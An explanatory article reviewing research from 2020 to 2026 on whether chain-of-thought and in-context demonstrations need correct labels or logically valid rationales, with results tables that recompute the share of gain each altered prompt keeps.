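# Chain-of-thought prompting with logically invalid examples

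## Examples in prompts, and the first doubts that they must be correct (to September 2022)

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model (a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next) to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The user puts a few solved problems into the prompt, with the working written out, and the model imitates them on a new problem. In 2022 the technique sharply raised scores on arithmetic and other multi-step tasks, and the obvious explanation was that the model learned a method from the worked steps. Later that year, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) reported in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that models did almost as well when the worked steps did not logically lead to the answer. Doubts about whether examples in a prompt need to be correct had begun earlier, with prompts that contained no working.

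### Demonstrations and rationales

A language model can pick up a task from its prompt, with no change to the model itself. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each solved example in the prompt a demonstration. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Demonstrations raised GPT-3's score only slightly on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, from 81.5 with none to 84.0 with one and 85.0 with many.

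In standard prompting, a demonstration consists of a question and its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a rationale, meaning the reasoning steps between the two. In their example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the question is how many balls he has now. The standard demonstration gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought demonstration first gives the reasoning: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Each demonstration is followed by a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After the standard demonstration, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought demonstration, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

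Much of the evidence on chain-of-thought prompting comes from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the collection, which people wrote for the project, and set about 1,000 problems aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes 4 batches of 2 dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people, so the solver has to work out that she baked 8 dozen, that this is 96 cookies, and that each person gets 6. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems after they trained it to write full solutions, and 5.2% after they trained it to give only the answer. Wei and colleagues later got a comparable effect without any further training. A handful of demonstrations with rationales more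 than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest GPT and Google PaLM models.

Wei and colleagues suggested that a rationale lets the model split a problem into smaller ones and spend more computation on the harder ones. They also described it as a window onto the model's behaviour, but cautioned that nobody could yet fully characterize the computations behind an answer. The common intuition, which Wang and colleagues later spelled out in order to test it, was that sound logic ought to be among the most important things in a rationale. If so, invalid steps should help little or even do worse than no steps, because the prompt would be teaching the model to reason wrongly.

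Wei and colleagues tested some variants of their method on GSM8K. To see whether extra computation alone would help, they had the model write a row of dots in place of reasoning, and the score stayed about the same as with standard prompting. Rationales placed after the answer did no better, and an equation without any words helped little. They also had three people write rationales independently, and every set beat standard prompting by a wide margin. But all of these rationales were meant to be correct, so none of the experiments tested the effect of replacing correct reasoning with wrong reasoning.

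### Two ways of counting what survives

An experiment that damages a prompt and then measures the model's performance can report the result as a share of the original score or as a share of the original improvement, and the two figures can differ greatly.

Share of performance kept = altered ÷ valid

Share of gain kept = (altered − baseline) ÷ (valid − baseline)

Here "valid" is accuracy with the intact demonstrations, "altered" is accuracy with the damaged ones, and "baseline" is accuracy without the component being studied. If that component is the rationale, the baseline is usually standard prompting. If it is plain question-and-answer demonstrations, the baseline is a prompt with no demonstrations.

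Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems with standard prompting, 50 with valid rationales and 42 with altered ones. The altered rationales keep 84% of the performance (42/50) but only 20% of the gain over standard prompting (2/10). Rationales that had no effect would still keep 80% of the performance, so keeping 84% is a much weaker result than it seems.

The gap between the share of performance kept and the share of gain kept depends on the baseline. If *p* is the share of performance kept and *b* is the baseline divided by the valid score, the share of gain kept is (*p* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*). When *b* is near zero, the two measures are nearly equal. When *b* is close to 1, there is hardly any gain to divide by, so a change of a point or two in accuracy can greatly change the result. The share of gain kept can also fall below zero if the altered demonstrations do worse than the baseline,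 or rise above 100% if they do better than the valid ones. On CoQA, for example, GPT-3 with no demonstrations kept 96% of its many-demonstration performance and, by definition, none of the gain.

### Random labels

In February 2022, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) asked in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* whether the answers in ordinary demonstrations need to be right. They used 26 datasets for tasks where the answer is a label from a short list or one of several choices, such as sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, hate speech detection and question answering. They tested six models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. These are usually counted as 12 because each was run in two ways. The "direct" method picks the label that is most likely given the input, and the "channel" method picks the label that makes the input most likely.

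The main comparison had three conditions: no demonstrations, 16 demonstrations with correct labels, and the same 16 with labels drawn at random from the task's list. For example, a sentence about circulation revenue rising in Finland and Sweden, correctly labeled "positive", might be labeled "neutral" instead. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

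Min and colleagues also tested a smaller group of datasets with every label wrong. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training in learning from demonstrations, kept 92% of the gain from demonstrations in classification and 100% in multiple choice. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. In classification, it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations.

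If the pairing of input and label did so little, something else in the demonstrations had to be producing the gain. They changed the other ingredients one at a time:

- The input text. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from a news collection cost 3 to 16 points in most of the models they tried.
- The label set. Random English words in place of the real labels cost the direct models 5 to 16 points. The channel models lost 2 at most, perhaps because they never have to produce a label.
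- The format. Demonstrations with the labels stripped out, or with labels and no inputs, did about as badly as no demonstrations, or worse.

The format of the examples mattered surprisingly much. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of the gain in classification when the examples were unrelated sentences with random labels, as long as each sentence was paired with a label.

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned in their original training to connect, say, a positive review with the word "positive", and that demonstrations bring this ability out. This fits an earlier theory. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) had argued that a model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in the prompt, and then continues in line with it. If so, a series of film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative"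 could point to the concept of sentiment even with some of the labels wrong.

### The reply, and where the dispute stands

The averages hid larger losses on some datasets. Min and colleagues themselves noted that GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (May 2022) investigated these exceptions in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*. They reran the test on 17 classification datasets, looked at each separately, and measured accuracy instead of the F1 score that the first study had used for classification. They then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each additional percentage point of incorrect labels, or about 31 points between all correct and all incorrect.

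They also proposed a measure which they called the ground-truth label effect ratio:

GLER = (correct labels − random labels) ÷ (correct labels − no demonstrations)

GLER is 1 minus the share of the demonstrations' gain that remains with random labels, so a GLER of 0.25 means that three quarters of the gain remains. Yoo and colleagues cut off values below 0 or above 1, which loses some information, as can be seen from their own accuracies. The last two columns of this table can be calculated from the other three.

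| Dataset and model | No demonstrations | Random labels | Correct labels | Performance kept | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-NeoX | 74.54 | 84.93 | 88.26 | 96% | 76% |
| Film reviews (SST-2), GPT-J | 75.46 | 53.58 | 90.25 | 59% | −148% |
| Question types (TREC), GPT-NeoX | 21.20 | 42.60 | 67.44 | 63% | 46% |
| Financial news, GPT-NeoX | 21.85 | 33.60 | 80.22 | 42% | 20% |

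On the same film reviews, GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) kept most of its gain from demonstrations when their labels were random, while GPT-J scored far below its result with no demonstrations. The cut-off sets GPT-J's GLER to exactly 1, the same value it would have if demonstrations with random labels had left its score unchanged.

Yoo and colleagues' most dramatic example is weaker than it looks. They opened with a hate speech dataset on which entirely wrong labels lowered GPT-J's score by up to 80 points. In their full results, GPT-J averaged 80.48% on this dataset with correct labels and 13.96% with all labels wrong, but it scored 89.49% with no demonstrations. Even correctly labeled demonstrations did not help, so there was no gain that could depend on the labels being correct. Making every label wrong is also a harsher test than using random labels, some of which are right by chance.

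Two of their other findings matter more. First, they replaced the label words with arbitrary letters, numbers or words but kept the pairing consistent, so that every positive review got the same meaningless tag. The models did better with these than with random labels, so they were almost certainly using the pairing. Second, the datasets on which labels seemed to matter least tended to be the ones the models could barely do. Some of the apparent robustness therefore came from models that learned nothing from the demonstrations, whether the labels were right or wrong.

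Work from 2023 mostly supports the reply. Margatina, Schick and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, found that demonstrations resembling the test question gave much better scores than randomly chosen ones. With these similar demonstrations, random labels hurt on almost every dataset they checked. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models can override what they already associate with a label and learn the pairing in the prompt. So the general claim that correct labels matter little has not held up. Still, some models surprisingly keep most of their gain with random labels when the task is familiar and the demonstrations are picked at random. How much they keep varies with the dataset, the model and even the wording of the template.

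### Altered rationales

Min and colleagues suspected that their finding about labels, which are single words or phrases, might carry over to tasks where the model writes free text, but they did not test this. In *Text and Patterns* (September 2022), Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh altered the rationales in chain-of-thought prompts, which are several sentences of argument. They mainly used PaLM-62B, which they considered the smallest model to gain significantly from the method, and reported that GPT-3 and Codex behaved the same way.

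They divided a rationale into three parts. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as the numbers in a sum or the names of players. Patterns are the structures that combine symbols, such as an equation. Text is the remaining words, which tie a number to toys or cookies. They then altered one part at a time and tested the effect on GSM8K, questions about dates, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and sorting numbers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three of these tasks. "Direct" is their name for standard prompting.

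| Prompt | GSM8K | Dates | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10.11 | 31.61 | 71.08 |
| Valid rationales | 27.37 | 45.18 | 93.67 |
| Symbols: abstract placeholders | 25.70 | 37.41 | 92.11 |
| Symbols: unusual values | 28.20 | 44.50 | 79.72 |
| Patterns: wrong | 24.39 | 44.84 | 46.02 |
| Patterns: nothing else left | 10.01 | 33.52 | 74.13 |
| Text: different people and things | 16.60 | not tested | 69.18 |
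| Text: unusual word order | 23.22 | 30.75 | 68.26 |

The symbols seemed to matter least. When Greek letters replaced the numbers in the examples, so that Shawn starts with α toys and ends with π, PaLM-62B kept 94% of its performance on GSM8K and 90% of its gain from chain-of-thought prompting. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh generalized from this, calling the exact symbols mostly immaterial. That claim is too strong for date questions, where placeholders kept 83% of the performance but only 43% of the gain.

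The wrong patterns come closest to wrong reasoning, because their rationales contained false statements, such as that 5 + 3 = 7 or that two days after 2 February is 6 February. With them, the model kept 89% of its performance and 83% of its gain on GSM8K, and nearly all of both on dates. On sorting, the wrong patterns did slightly better than the right ones (64.80% against 60.6%).

In the sports task, by contrast, false statements in the examples sharply reduced accuracy. A valid rationale in this task says which sport a player plays and which sport an action belongs to, and the sentence is plausible if the two match. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh made the second statement false, for instance by assigning a basketball move to soccer. Accuracy fell from 93.67% to 46.02%, which is 25 points below direct prompting and slightly below chance for a yes-or-no question. They suggested that the model might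 be actively producing wrong answers, which would mean it did learn something from the faulty rationales. The location of the error seems to matter. A false sum in one demonstration need not stop the model from doing its own sums correctly, whereas the false statement in the sports task breaks the link between the facts and the verdict, and the task consists only of making that link. The sports result contradicts the paper's abstract, which calls factual patterns "practically immaterial" to the method's success.

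When the question was about Shawn's toys but the rationale was about Teddy's cookies, GSM8K accuracy dropped to 16.60%, leaving 38% of the gain, even though every number and equation in the rationale was right. On GSM8K, this did more damage than keeping the rationale on topic and making its calculations false. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also rewrote the rationales in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("With 5 toys, Shawn started"). This removed the whole gain on dates, where false dates had barely lowered accuracy. Equations with no words around them gave no gain on GSM8K. They interpreted these results to mean that a rationale mainly shows the model what kind of thing to write, and does less to teach it how to solve the problem.

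Wang and colleagues objected that most of these altered rationales were still correct, because the questions had been changed to match. The objection is fair for most of the symbol tests. If the question says that Shawn has 5.5 toys and gets 2.5 from each parent, then 5.5 + 5 = 10.5 is valid reasoning, and a high score shows only that the model can handle unusual numbers. However, one of the sample rationales in these tests is wrong, because it adds a day to 30 April 3069 and gets 31 April, a date that does not exist. The objection also does not apply to the wrong patterns, since 5 + 3 = 7 is false whatever the question says.

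Wang and colleagues' second complaint, that the kinds of error were too limited, does apply to the wrong patterns. A rationale with a wrong sum can still show the right plan, such as working out how many toys Shawn got from his parents and adding them to the ones he had. A model that followed the plan and did its own arithmetic would get the answer. The experiment therefore did not test rationales in which the plan is also wrong and the steps do not lead toward the answer. To their knowledge, Wang and colleagues were the first to test these.

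## The experiment with invalid reasoning, and its repeat on harder tasks (December 2022 to 2023)

For their experiment, published in December 2022, Wang and colleagues chose two tests on which rationales had already brought large gains. One was GSM8K, from which they randomly sampled 800 of the 1,319 test problems to keep costs down. The other was Bamboogle, which has 125 questions that require combining several facts. Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They also tried the original GPT-3, but even valid rationales helped it little, so they could learn little from it about invalid ones.

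### Wrong plans with correct sums

Wang and colleagues divided a rationale into bridging objects and language templates. Bridging objects are the intermediate items a solver needs to reach the answer, such as numbers and equations in arithmetic, or the names of people and places in factual questions. Language templates are the words around them. A wrong sum makes only a bridging object incorrect, and Wang and colleagues wanted to make both parts invalid, so that almost nothing in the rationale would help solve the problem.

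In one of their eight arithmetic demonstrations, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 + 42 = 74 and then subtracts 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid one has these steps:

1. Leah's 32 chocolates and her sister's 42, copied from the question.
2. 42 − 32 = 10, the number of chocolates the sister has more than Leah. This is true but useless for finding the total.
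3. 10 + 35 = 45, which adds the eaten chocolates to that difference for no reason.
4. 45 − 6 = 39, where the 6 comes from nowhere.

The demonstration then gives the correct answer, 39. In a factual demonstration, the question is who the grandchild of Dambar Shah is. The valid rationale goes from Dambar Shah to a son and then to a grandson, Rudra Shah. The invalid one goes from Dambar Shah to the kingdom he ruled, then to the prince who founded it, and then to that prince's child, who is also supposed to be Rudra Shah.

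All the calculations in the eight invalid arithmetic rationales are correct, and the mistakes are in the choice of what to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's wrong patterns instead had incorrect calculations within a sensible plan. Neither experiment combined both kinds of mistake.

### How much the models lost

The table gives the results for text-davinci-002 and three other models: its successor text-davinci-003, Google's PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training that included written reasoning on both kinds of task. The GSM8K figures are percentages of correct answers, and the Bamboogle figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the right one. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

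| Model and test | Standard | Valid | Invalid | Performance kept | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 81% | 73% |
| text-davinci-002, Bamboogle | 20.6 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 87% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94% | 92% |
| text-davinci-003, Bamboogle | 25.1 | 59.5 | 56.4 | 95% | 91% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 86% | 76% |
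| PaLM, Bamboogle | 31.0 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 84% | 63% |
| Flan-PaLM, GSM8K | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 101% |
| Flan-PaLM, Bamboogle | 36.5 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 93% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues summarized their main result by saying that invalid rationales achieved over 80–90% of the performance of valid ones. With text-davinci-002, final-answer scores were 81% and 87% of those with valid rationales, but invalid rationales kept only 73% and 76% of the gain from valid ones. About a quarter of that gain therefore depended on the reasoning being valid. Across all four models, the share of the gain kept ranged from 63% to 101%.

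The upper end of "80–90%" comes from a second way of scoring. Wang and colleagues also checked how many of the necessary intermediate numbers or names appeared in the model's rationale, since a rationale can be right until the last step. On this measure, text-davinci-002 with invalid examples kept 91% of its performance on GSM8K and 98% on Bamboogle. Standard prompting produces no steps to score, so these figures have no measured baseline.

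In the abstract of a workshop version, Wang and colleagues wrote that invalid demonstrations affect chain-of-thought reasoning "little". In the abstract of the final version, from July 2023, they claimed only that such reasoning is possible even with invalid demonstrations, which fits the results better. Of the 800 GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 got 134 right only with the valid prompt and 62 right only with the invalid one. If validity made no difference, a split this uneven would come up less than once in a million tries. Wang and colleagues cited the 62 as evidence that there was no strong connection between valid demonstrations and good answers. But almost any change to a prompt will turn some wrong answers into right ones, so the ratio between the two counts matters more, and it is better than two to one in favour of valid reasoning. On Bamboogle the split was 14 to 6, which could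 easily be chance.

Of the 388 problems the model solved with valid rationales, it solved 254, or 65%, with invalid ones. It also solved 62 others with invalid rationales. The 81% includes those 62, so it is higher than the share of the original 388 that the model still solved.

Still, a model that had learned to reason from the demonstrations should have done far worse. Wang and colleagues read the rationales it wrote after seeing the invalid prompt and found that, unlike those in the prompt, almost all that reached a correct answer used valid steps. Accuracy dropped about as much on problems that take few steps as on problems that take many. They also compared 20 problems that the model got wrong only with the invalid prompt against 20 that it got wrong only with the valid prompt. Both groups had a similar mix of miscalculations, missing steps and misread questions, although 20 is a small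 number for comparing three kinds of error.

### Relevance and coherence

An invalid rationale about Leah's chocolates still discusses the chocolates and uses the numbers in the question, and its steps still seem to be in order. Wang and colleagues called these properties relevance and coherence. To test their importance, they removed one property at a time from the valid rationales, changing the bridging objects ("objects" in the table), the language templates ("words"), or both. The table shows the results for text-davinci-002.

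| Demonstrations | The chocolate example | GSM8K | Gain kept | Bamboogle | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5 | 100% | 45.2 | 100% |
| Invalid reasoning | 42 − 32 = 10; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 | 73% | 39.4 | 76% |
| Objects out of order | Leah starts with 32 + 42 = 74 | 35.8 | 62% | 37.4 | 68% |
| Objects irrelevant | 19 + 31 = 50; 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5 | 37% | 34.0 | 54% |
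| Words out of order | The eating comes before the starting amounts | 25.8 | 31% | 32.1 | 47% |
| Words irrelevant | Right equations, but about growing hair | 32.8 | 53% | 29.4 | 36% |
| Both out of order | Both of the disorders above | 23.1 | 23% | 33.8 | 54% |
| Both irrelevant | Growing hair, with 19, 31 and 29 | 11.0 | −13% | 23.9 | 13% |
| Standard | No rationale | 15.4 | 0% | 20.6 | 0% |

All of these changes hurt performance more than invalid reasoning did. For example, if a rationale says that Leah has 19 chocolates and her sister has 31, so they have 19 + 31 = 50 in total, the reasoning is valid but solves a different problem from the one asked. Demonstrations of this kind lowered the GSM8K score to 27.5%, compared with 39.5% for invalid reasoning about the right problem. When the rationales also told a different story from the question, the model did worse than with no rationales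 at all.

The model's output helps to explain this. With wholly irrelevant demonstrations, 15 of the 20 rationales that Wang and colleagues checked were irrelevant to their own question. Many were about cats and dogs or passengers on buses, which they guessed were common topics in the mathematical part of the model's training data. When the words in the demonstrations were out of order, 14 of 20 rationales were out of order too. So text-davinci-002 copied the irrelevance and disorder of its demonstrations, but not their bad logic. One possible reason is that the irrelevant demonstrations all follow one simple rule, which is to ignore the question, whereas each invalid rationale is wrong in a different way, so there is no common pattern to copy.

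The ranking does not hold for every model. PaLM scored 25.7 on Bamboogle when the objects were out of order, below standard prompting, and 47.7 when they were irrelevant, slightly above its score with invalid reasoning. Text-davinci-003 lost only about 3 points on GSM8K from irrelevant words, the same as from invalid reasoning, but it fell to 16.2% when everything was irrelevant. Flan-PaLM's GSM8K score stayed between 63.9% and 65.8% under every alteration, compared with 21.8% under standard prompting. For this model, the demonstrations seem to have done little more than get it to write out its working.

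### What else changed in the prompts

These comparisons don't cleanly isolate the effect of order, because putting steps out of order also makes them invalid. In the version of the chocolate example with its objects out of order, Leah starts with 74 chocolates, the sisters have 39 in total, and after eating 35 they have 42 left. The demonstration then gives 39 as the answer, which contradicts its last step. The invalid rationales, by contrast, end with the answer given. The extra loss could therefore come from the disorder or from the mismatch between the rationale and the answer.

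There was already some evidence that such a break does harm. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues shuffled the parts of a prompt's demonstrations. Accuracy fell from 91.7% to 17.0% when they gave each rationale another demonstration's answer, but only to 73.8% when they swapped the questions and left each rationale with its own answer. The second result also gives reason to doubt how much relevance matters, because most of the accuracy remained even though every rationale was about the wrong problem, much like Wang and colleagues' stories about hair.

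Another difficulty is that the GSM8K comparison between 27.5% and 39.5% mixes the effect of irrelevant numbers with the effect of wrong answers. The demonstrations with irrelevant numbers also end in wrong answers. The chocolate example, for instance, ends in 21 instead of 39. Seven of the eight invalid arithmetic demonstrations end in the right answer, and the other, a problem about lost golf balls, ends in 37 instead of 33. (Only two of the four invalid factual demonstrations end in the right answer.)

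Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, got a much worse result from demonstrations with wrong answers. They kept the right plan but put in false sums, so in the problem about Leah and her sister's chocolates, 32 + 42 became 62 and the final answer became 27. On GSM8K problems, text-davinci-002 scored 57.5% with valid rationales, 26.5% with standard prompting and 16.5% with the false sums. The damage depended on the task and the model. On a task that involved joining the last letters of two words, text-davinci-002 scored 99.5% with equally wrong demonstrations, against 16% with standard prompting. On GSM8K, the original GPT-3 kept about half of the improvement that valid rationales gave it over standard prompting. Ye and colleagues concluded that models rely on the steps they are shown, though partly wrong steps can still help.

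One of Wang and colleagues' conditions avoids the problem of wrong answers. It makes only the words irrelevant, so the chocolate example keeps both equations and the answer 39 but tells a different story. With these demonstrations, text-davinci-002 scored 32.8% on GSM8K and PaLM scored 20.4%, both well below their scores with invalid reasoning. This is the best support for the claim that staying on the subject matters more than being logical, at least for these two models. Text-davinci-003 scored the same in both conditions.

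Wang and colleagues also wrote the invalid rationales by hand, one set for each test. They tried to generate them automatically but found it too hard. They said they would like a more systematic treatment, perhaps based on known types of logical fallacy. Without a second set of invalid rationales, nobody can tell how much of the 9-point loss on GSM8K is due to invalid reasoning in general and how much to these eight examples.

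### Skills the models already had

Wang and colleagues concluded that text-davinci-002 had learned most of its reasoning in pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text, and learned little about how to reason from the prompt. In their view, the demonstrations mainly show the model that its output should be a series of relevant steps in order, which it then produces using skills it already has. Min and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about the labels in demonstrations.

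The differences between the models fit this account. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on both kinds of task, lost nothing on GSM8K, and text-davinci-003 lost less than the weaker text-davinci-002. But the account doesn't fully explain the result. PaLM lost more than a third of its gain on Bamboogle, and text-davinci-002 lost about a quarter of its gain on both tests, so valid steps did improve the scores of the models that most needed help.

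Wang and colleagues concluded that the success of chain-of-thought prompting on familiar tasks is not enough to show that models can learn to reason from a prompt, though they did not rule it out. They recommended testing this on tasks where a model has less prior knowledge. They also saw a drawback in the result. If the invalid prompt is taken as an instruction to write invalid reasoning, the model failed to follow it, and a model that relies on prior knowledge might ignore other unusual but important information in a prompt. Their study left out symbolic puzzles, such as tracking a coin through several flips, because the steps are so alike that there is hardly any order or wording to disturb.

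Newer models soon scored about the same with invalid demonstrations as with valid ones. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) reused the eight invalid arithmetic demonstrations as a side check. ChatGPT scored 79.2% on GSM8K with them and 77.3% with valid ones, and GPT-4 scored 89.5% and 89.8%. They also tested logic puzzles, using invalid solutions with wrong answers that they had ChatGPT write. ChatGPT's score dropped only from 76.8% to 74.3%. They did not report scores for standard prompting, so it is unknown how much of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting remained with invalid demonstrations. That figure may not mean much for these models, since ChatGPT often writes out its steps without any demonstration.

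Invalid reasoning can improve a model's answers if the prompt labels it as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four demonstrations, each with a valid rationale and an invalid one labelled as a wrong explanation. Its score rose from 69.2% to 76.0% on GSM8K and from 40.8% to 45.6% on Bamboogle. Using disordered or irrelevant rationales as the wrong explanations helped more, with GSM8K scores of about 79% to 80%. These results make it less likely that the model simply ignores bad examples. But the new prompts also contained twice as many rationales, which may account for some of the improvement.

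### Twenty-three harder tasks

The first experiment used only two tests, one of them school arithmetic, and critics objected that the tasks were too few and too easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks taken from a collection of more than 200. Its makers kept only tasks on which the best reported model did not beat the average human rater. The tasks range from understanding dates to evaluating logical expressions, and each has about 200 to 250 questions.

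Schaeffer and colleagues could afford to test only one model, and they chose Codex, which OpenAI had trained heavily on code. In earlier results, Codex had gained more from chain-of-thought prompting on these tasks than PaLM or InstructGPT. They compared three kinds of prompt: answers only, three demonstrations with valid rationales, and the same three with invalid rationales. They wrote each invalid rationale once and did not adjust it to improve the score.

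One question was the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )". The invalid rationale reduces "not not True" to "not True" on the grounds that English does not allow multiple negatives. It then makes a similar reduction and reaches False, the right answer. The rationale for a date problem includes the false step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. All the invalid rationales led to correct answers, so this experiment cannot separate valid reasoning from right answers either.

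On average over the 23 tasks, valid rationales did best, invalid ones came close behind, and answers alone did worst. Schaeffer and colleagues showed these averages in a chart without giving the figures, so the share of the gain that invalid rationales kept can only be estimated. Coming close behind is a weaker result than the "equivalent gains" in their title. They also wrote that completely illogical reasoning does not significantly harm performance, but their rationale for the logical expression is not completely illogical, since it begins with a correct statement of the order of operations and ends with a correct step.

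Results differed greatly between tasks, and none of the three prompts was best on all of them. Most of Codex's improvement with valid rationales came from the algorithmic tasks, which are solved by following a fixed procedure. On tasks about ordinary language, valid rationales helped only moderately or made performance worse. Tasks on which valid rationales do not help cannot show whether invalid ones help less, but including them brings the averages for valid and invalid rationales closer together. The repeat does show that the effect extends beyond the two easy tests. It is less informative about the size of the effect, and it does not show whether other models would behave like Codex.

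While preparing their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the published "valid" rationales for at least three of the tasks already contained errors. In an arithmetic problem, the rationale changed −41 to −61 partway through, then gave −61 × −3 as 123, which is the right answer to the original problem but not to that multiplication. In a navigation problem, the rationale gave a position as (0, 7) instead of (0, 0). The third error was only a misspelled name, "Vine" for "Vina". The prompts' writers confirmed all three errors and accepted the corrections. These errors are much milder than the lack of a valid plan, but they had gone unnoticed in prompts that worked well.

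## Newer models, larger prompts and training on wrong reasoning (2024 to 2026)

Wang and colleagues used at most eight demonstrations in a prompt and did not test symbolic puzzles. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested one such puzzle, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded words about as well when the steps in the prompt's single demonstration were random letters. But invalid demonstrations do much more harm when a prompt contains many of them. For many recent models, even valid demonstrations no longer help, so there is no benefit for invalid ones to match.

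### Forty wrong demonstrations instead of five

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, compared prompts with four or five demonstrations against prompts with up to 40, most of them written by GPT-4. They falsified the rationales by a fixed rule for each task and left the final answers correct. On GSM8K, they swapped addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. On date questions, they moved the dates by 30 days. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have flipped it or left it alone, they changed "flipped" to "not flipped".

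With four or five demonstrations, the false rationales made little difference. With 40, accuracy on GSM8K and on date questions fell by about half, and the share of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting that remained must be even smaller than the share of accuracy that remained.

False rationales hardly lowered accuracy on the coin task. Yang and colleagues think this is because the task has only two possible answers, so the model can link questions to correct answers without using the steps. When they kept the rationales valid but reversed the answers, accuracy fell faster on this task than on the other two, because the model learned to give the opposite answer. Even a model with 8 billion parameters did this.

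In their account, what the model learned in pretraining competes with what the examples in the prompt have in common to determine the output. A few examples have little effect against pretraining, but each new one increases the prompt's influence. This fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which a model infers a hidden concept from its prompt. Five sums with unusual answers are weak evidence that the rules of arithmetic have changed, but 40 are much stronger evidence.

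The type of error may matter as well as the number of examples. A rule such as "swap plus and minus" gives the model a pattern to copy, which Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales did not. Yang and colleagues did not test 40 rationales with unrelated errors.

Pairing questions with the wrong rationales had a much smaller effect. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept every question and answer in a set of geometry demonstrations but replaced all the rationales with the first one. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-8B scored 57.62% with both the original and the mismatched rationales, and Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher with the mismatched ones. With 128, the mismatched rationales lowered the two models' scores by 1.25 and 2.51 points, respectively. Chung and colleagues concluded that models learn procedures from the rationales once there are enough of them. But these drops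 are small, and they also found that reordering the demonstrations is enough to change scores on such tasks, especially in longer prompts. The result with 16 demonstrations also counts against Wang and colleagues' claim about relevance, since 15 of the 16 rationales were about a different problem. However, Qwen3 models write out long reasoning before they answer anyway, so they may need less from the prompt.

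### Models that no longer need demonstrations

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations came from a scoring error. Common test programs for GSM8K take the last number in a model's output as its answer. Without demonstrations, models often put the answer in "boxed" notation, as instructed, and the programs marked some correct answers wrong. Demonstrations led the models to end their output in the format the programs expected. After the researchers corrected the scoring, recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series generally did as well or better without demonstrations, both on GSM8K and on MATH, a collection of harder competition problems.

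The share of gain kept is therefore not meaningful for these models. The lack of gain may also explain why ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored about the same with valid and invalid demonstrations in 2023. However, unlike standard prompting, the baseline here also told the model to reason step by step, so the model wrote a rationale with or without examples.

Cheng and colleagues then damaged the demonstrations far more than anyone testing invalid logic had. They replaced half of the text with "XXX" or shuffled all the words, and in most cases accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, but their own results suggest that this is overstated. LLaMA3.1-8B had almost the same GSM8K score with eight demonstrations as with none, but it got 92 problems right only with them and 91 right only without them, so the demonstrations clearly affected what it wrote.

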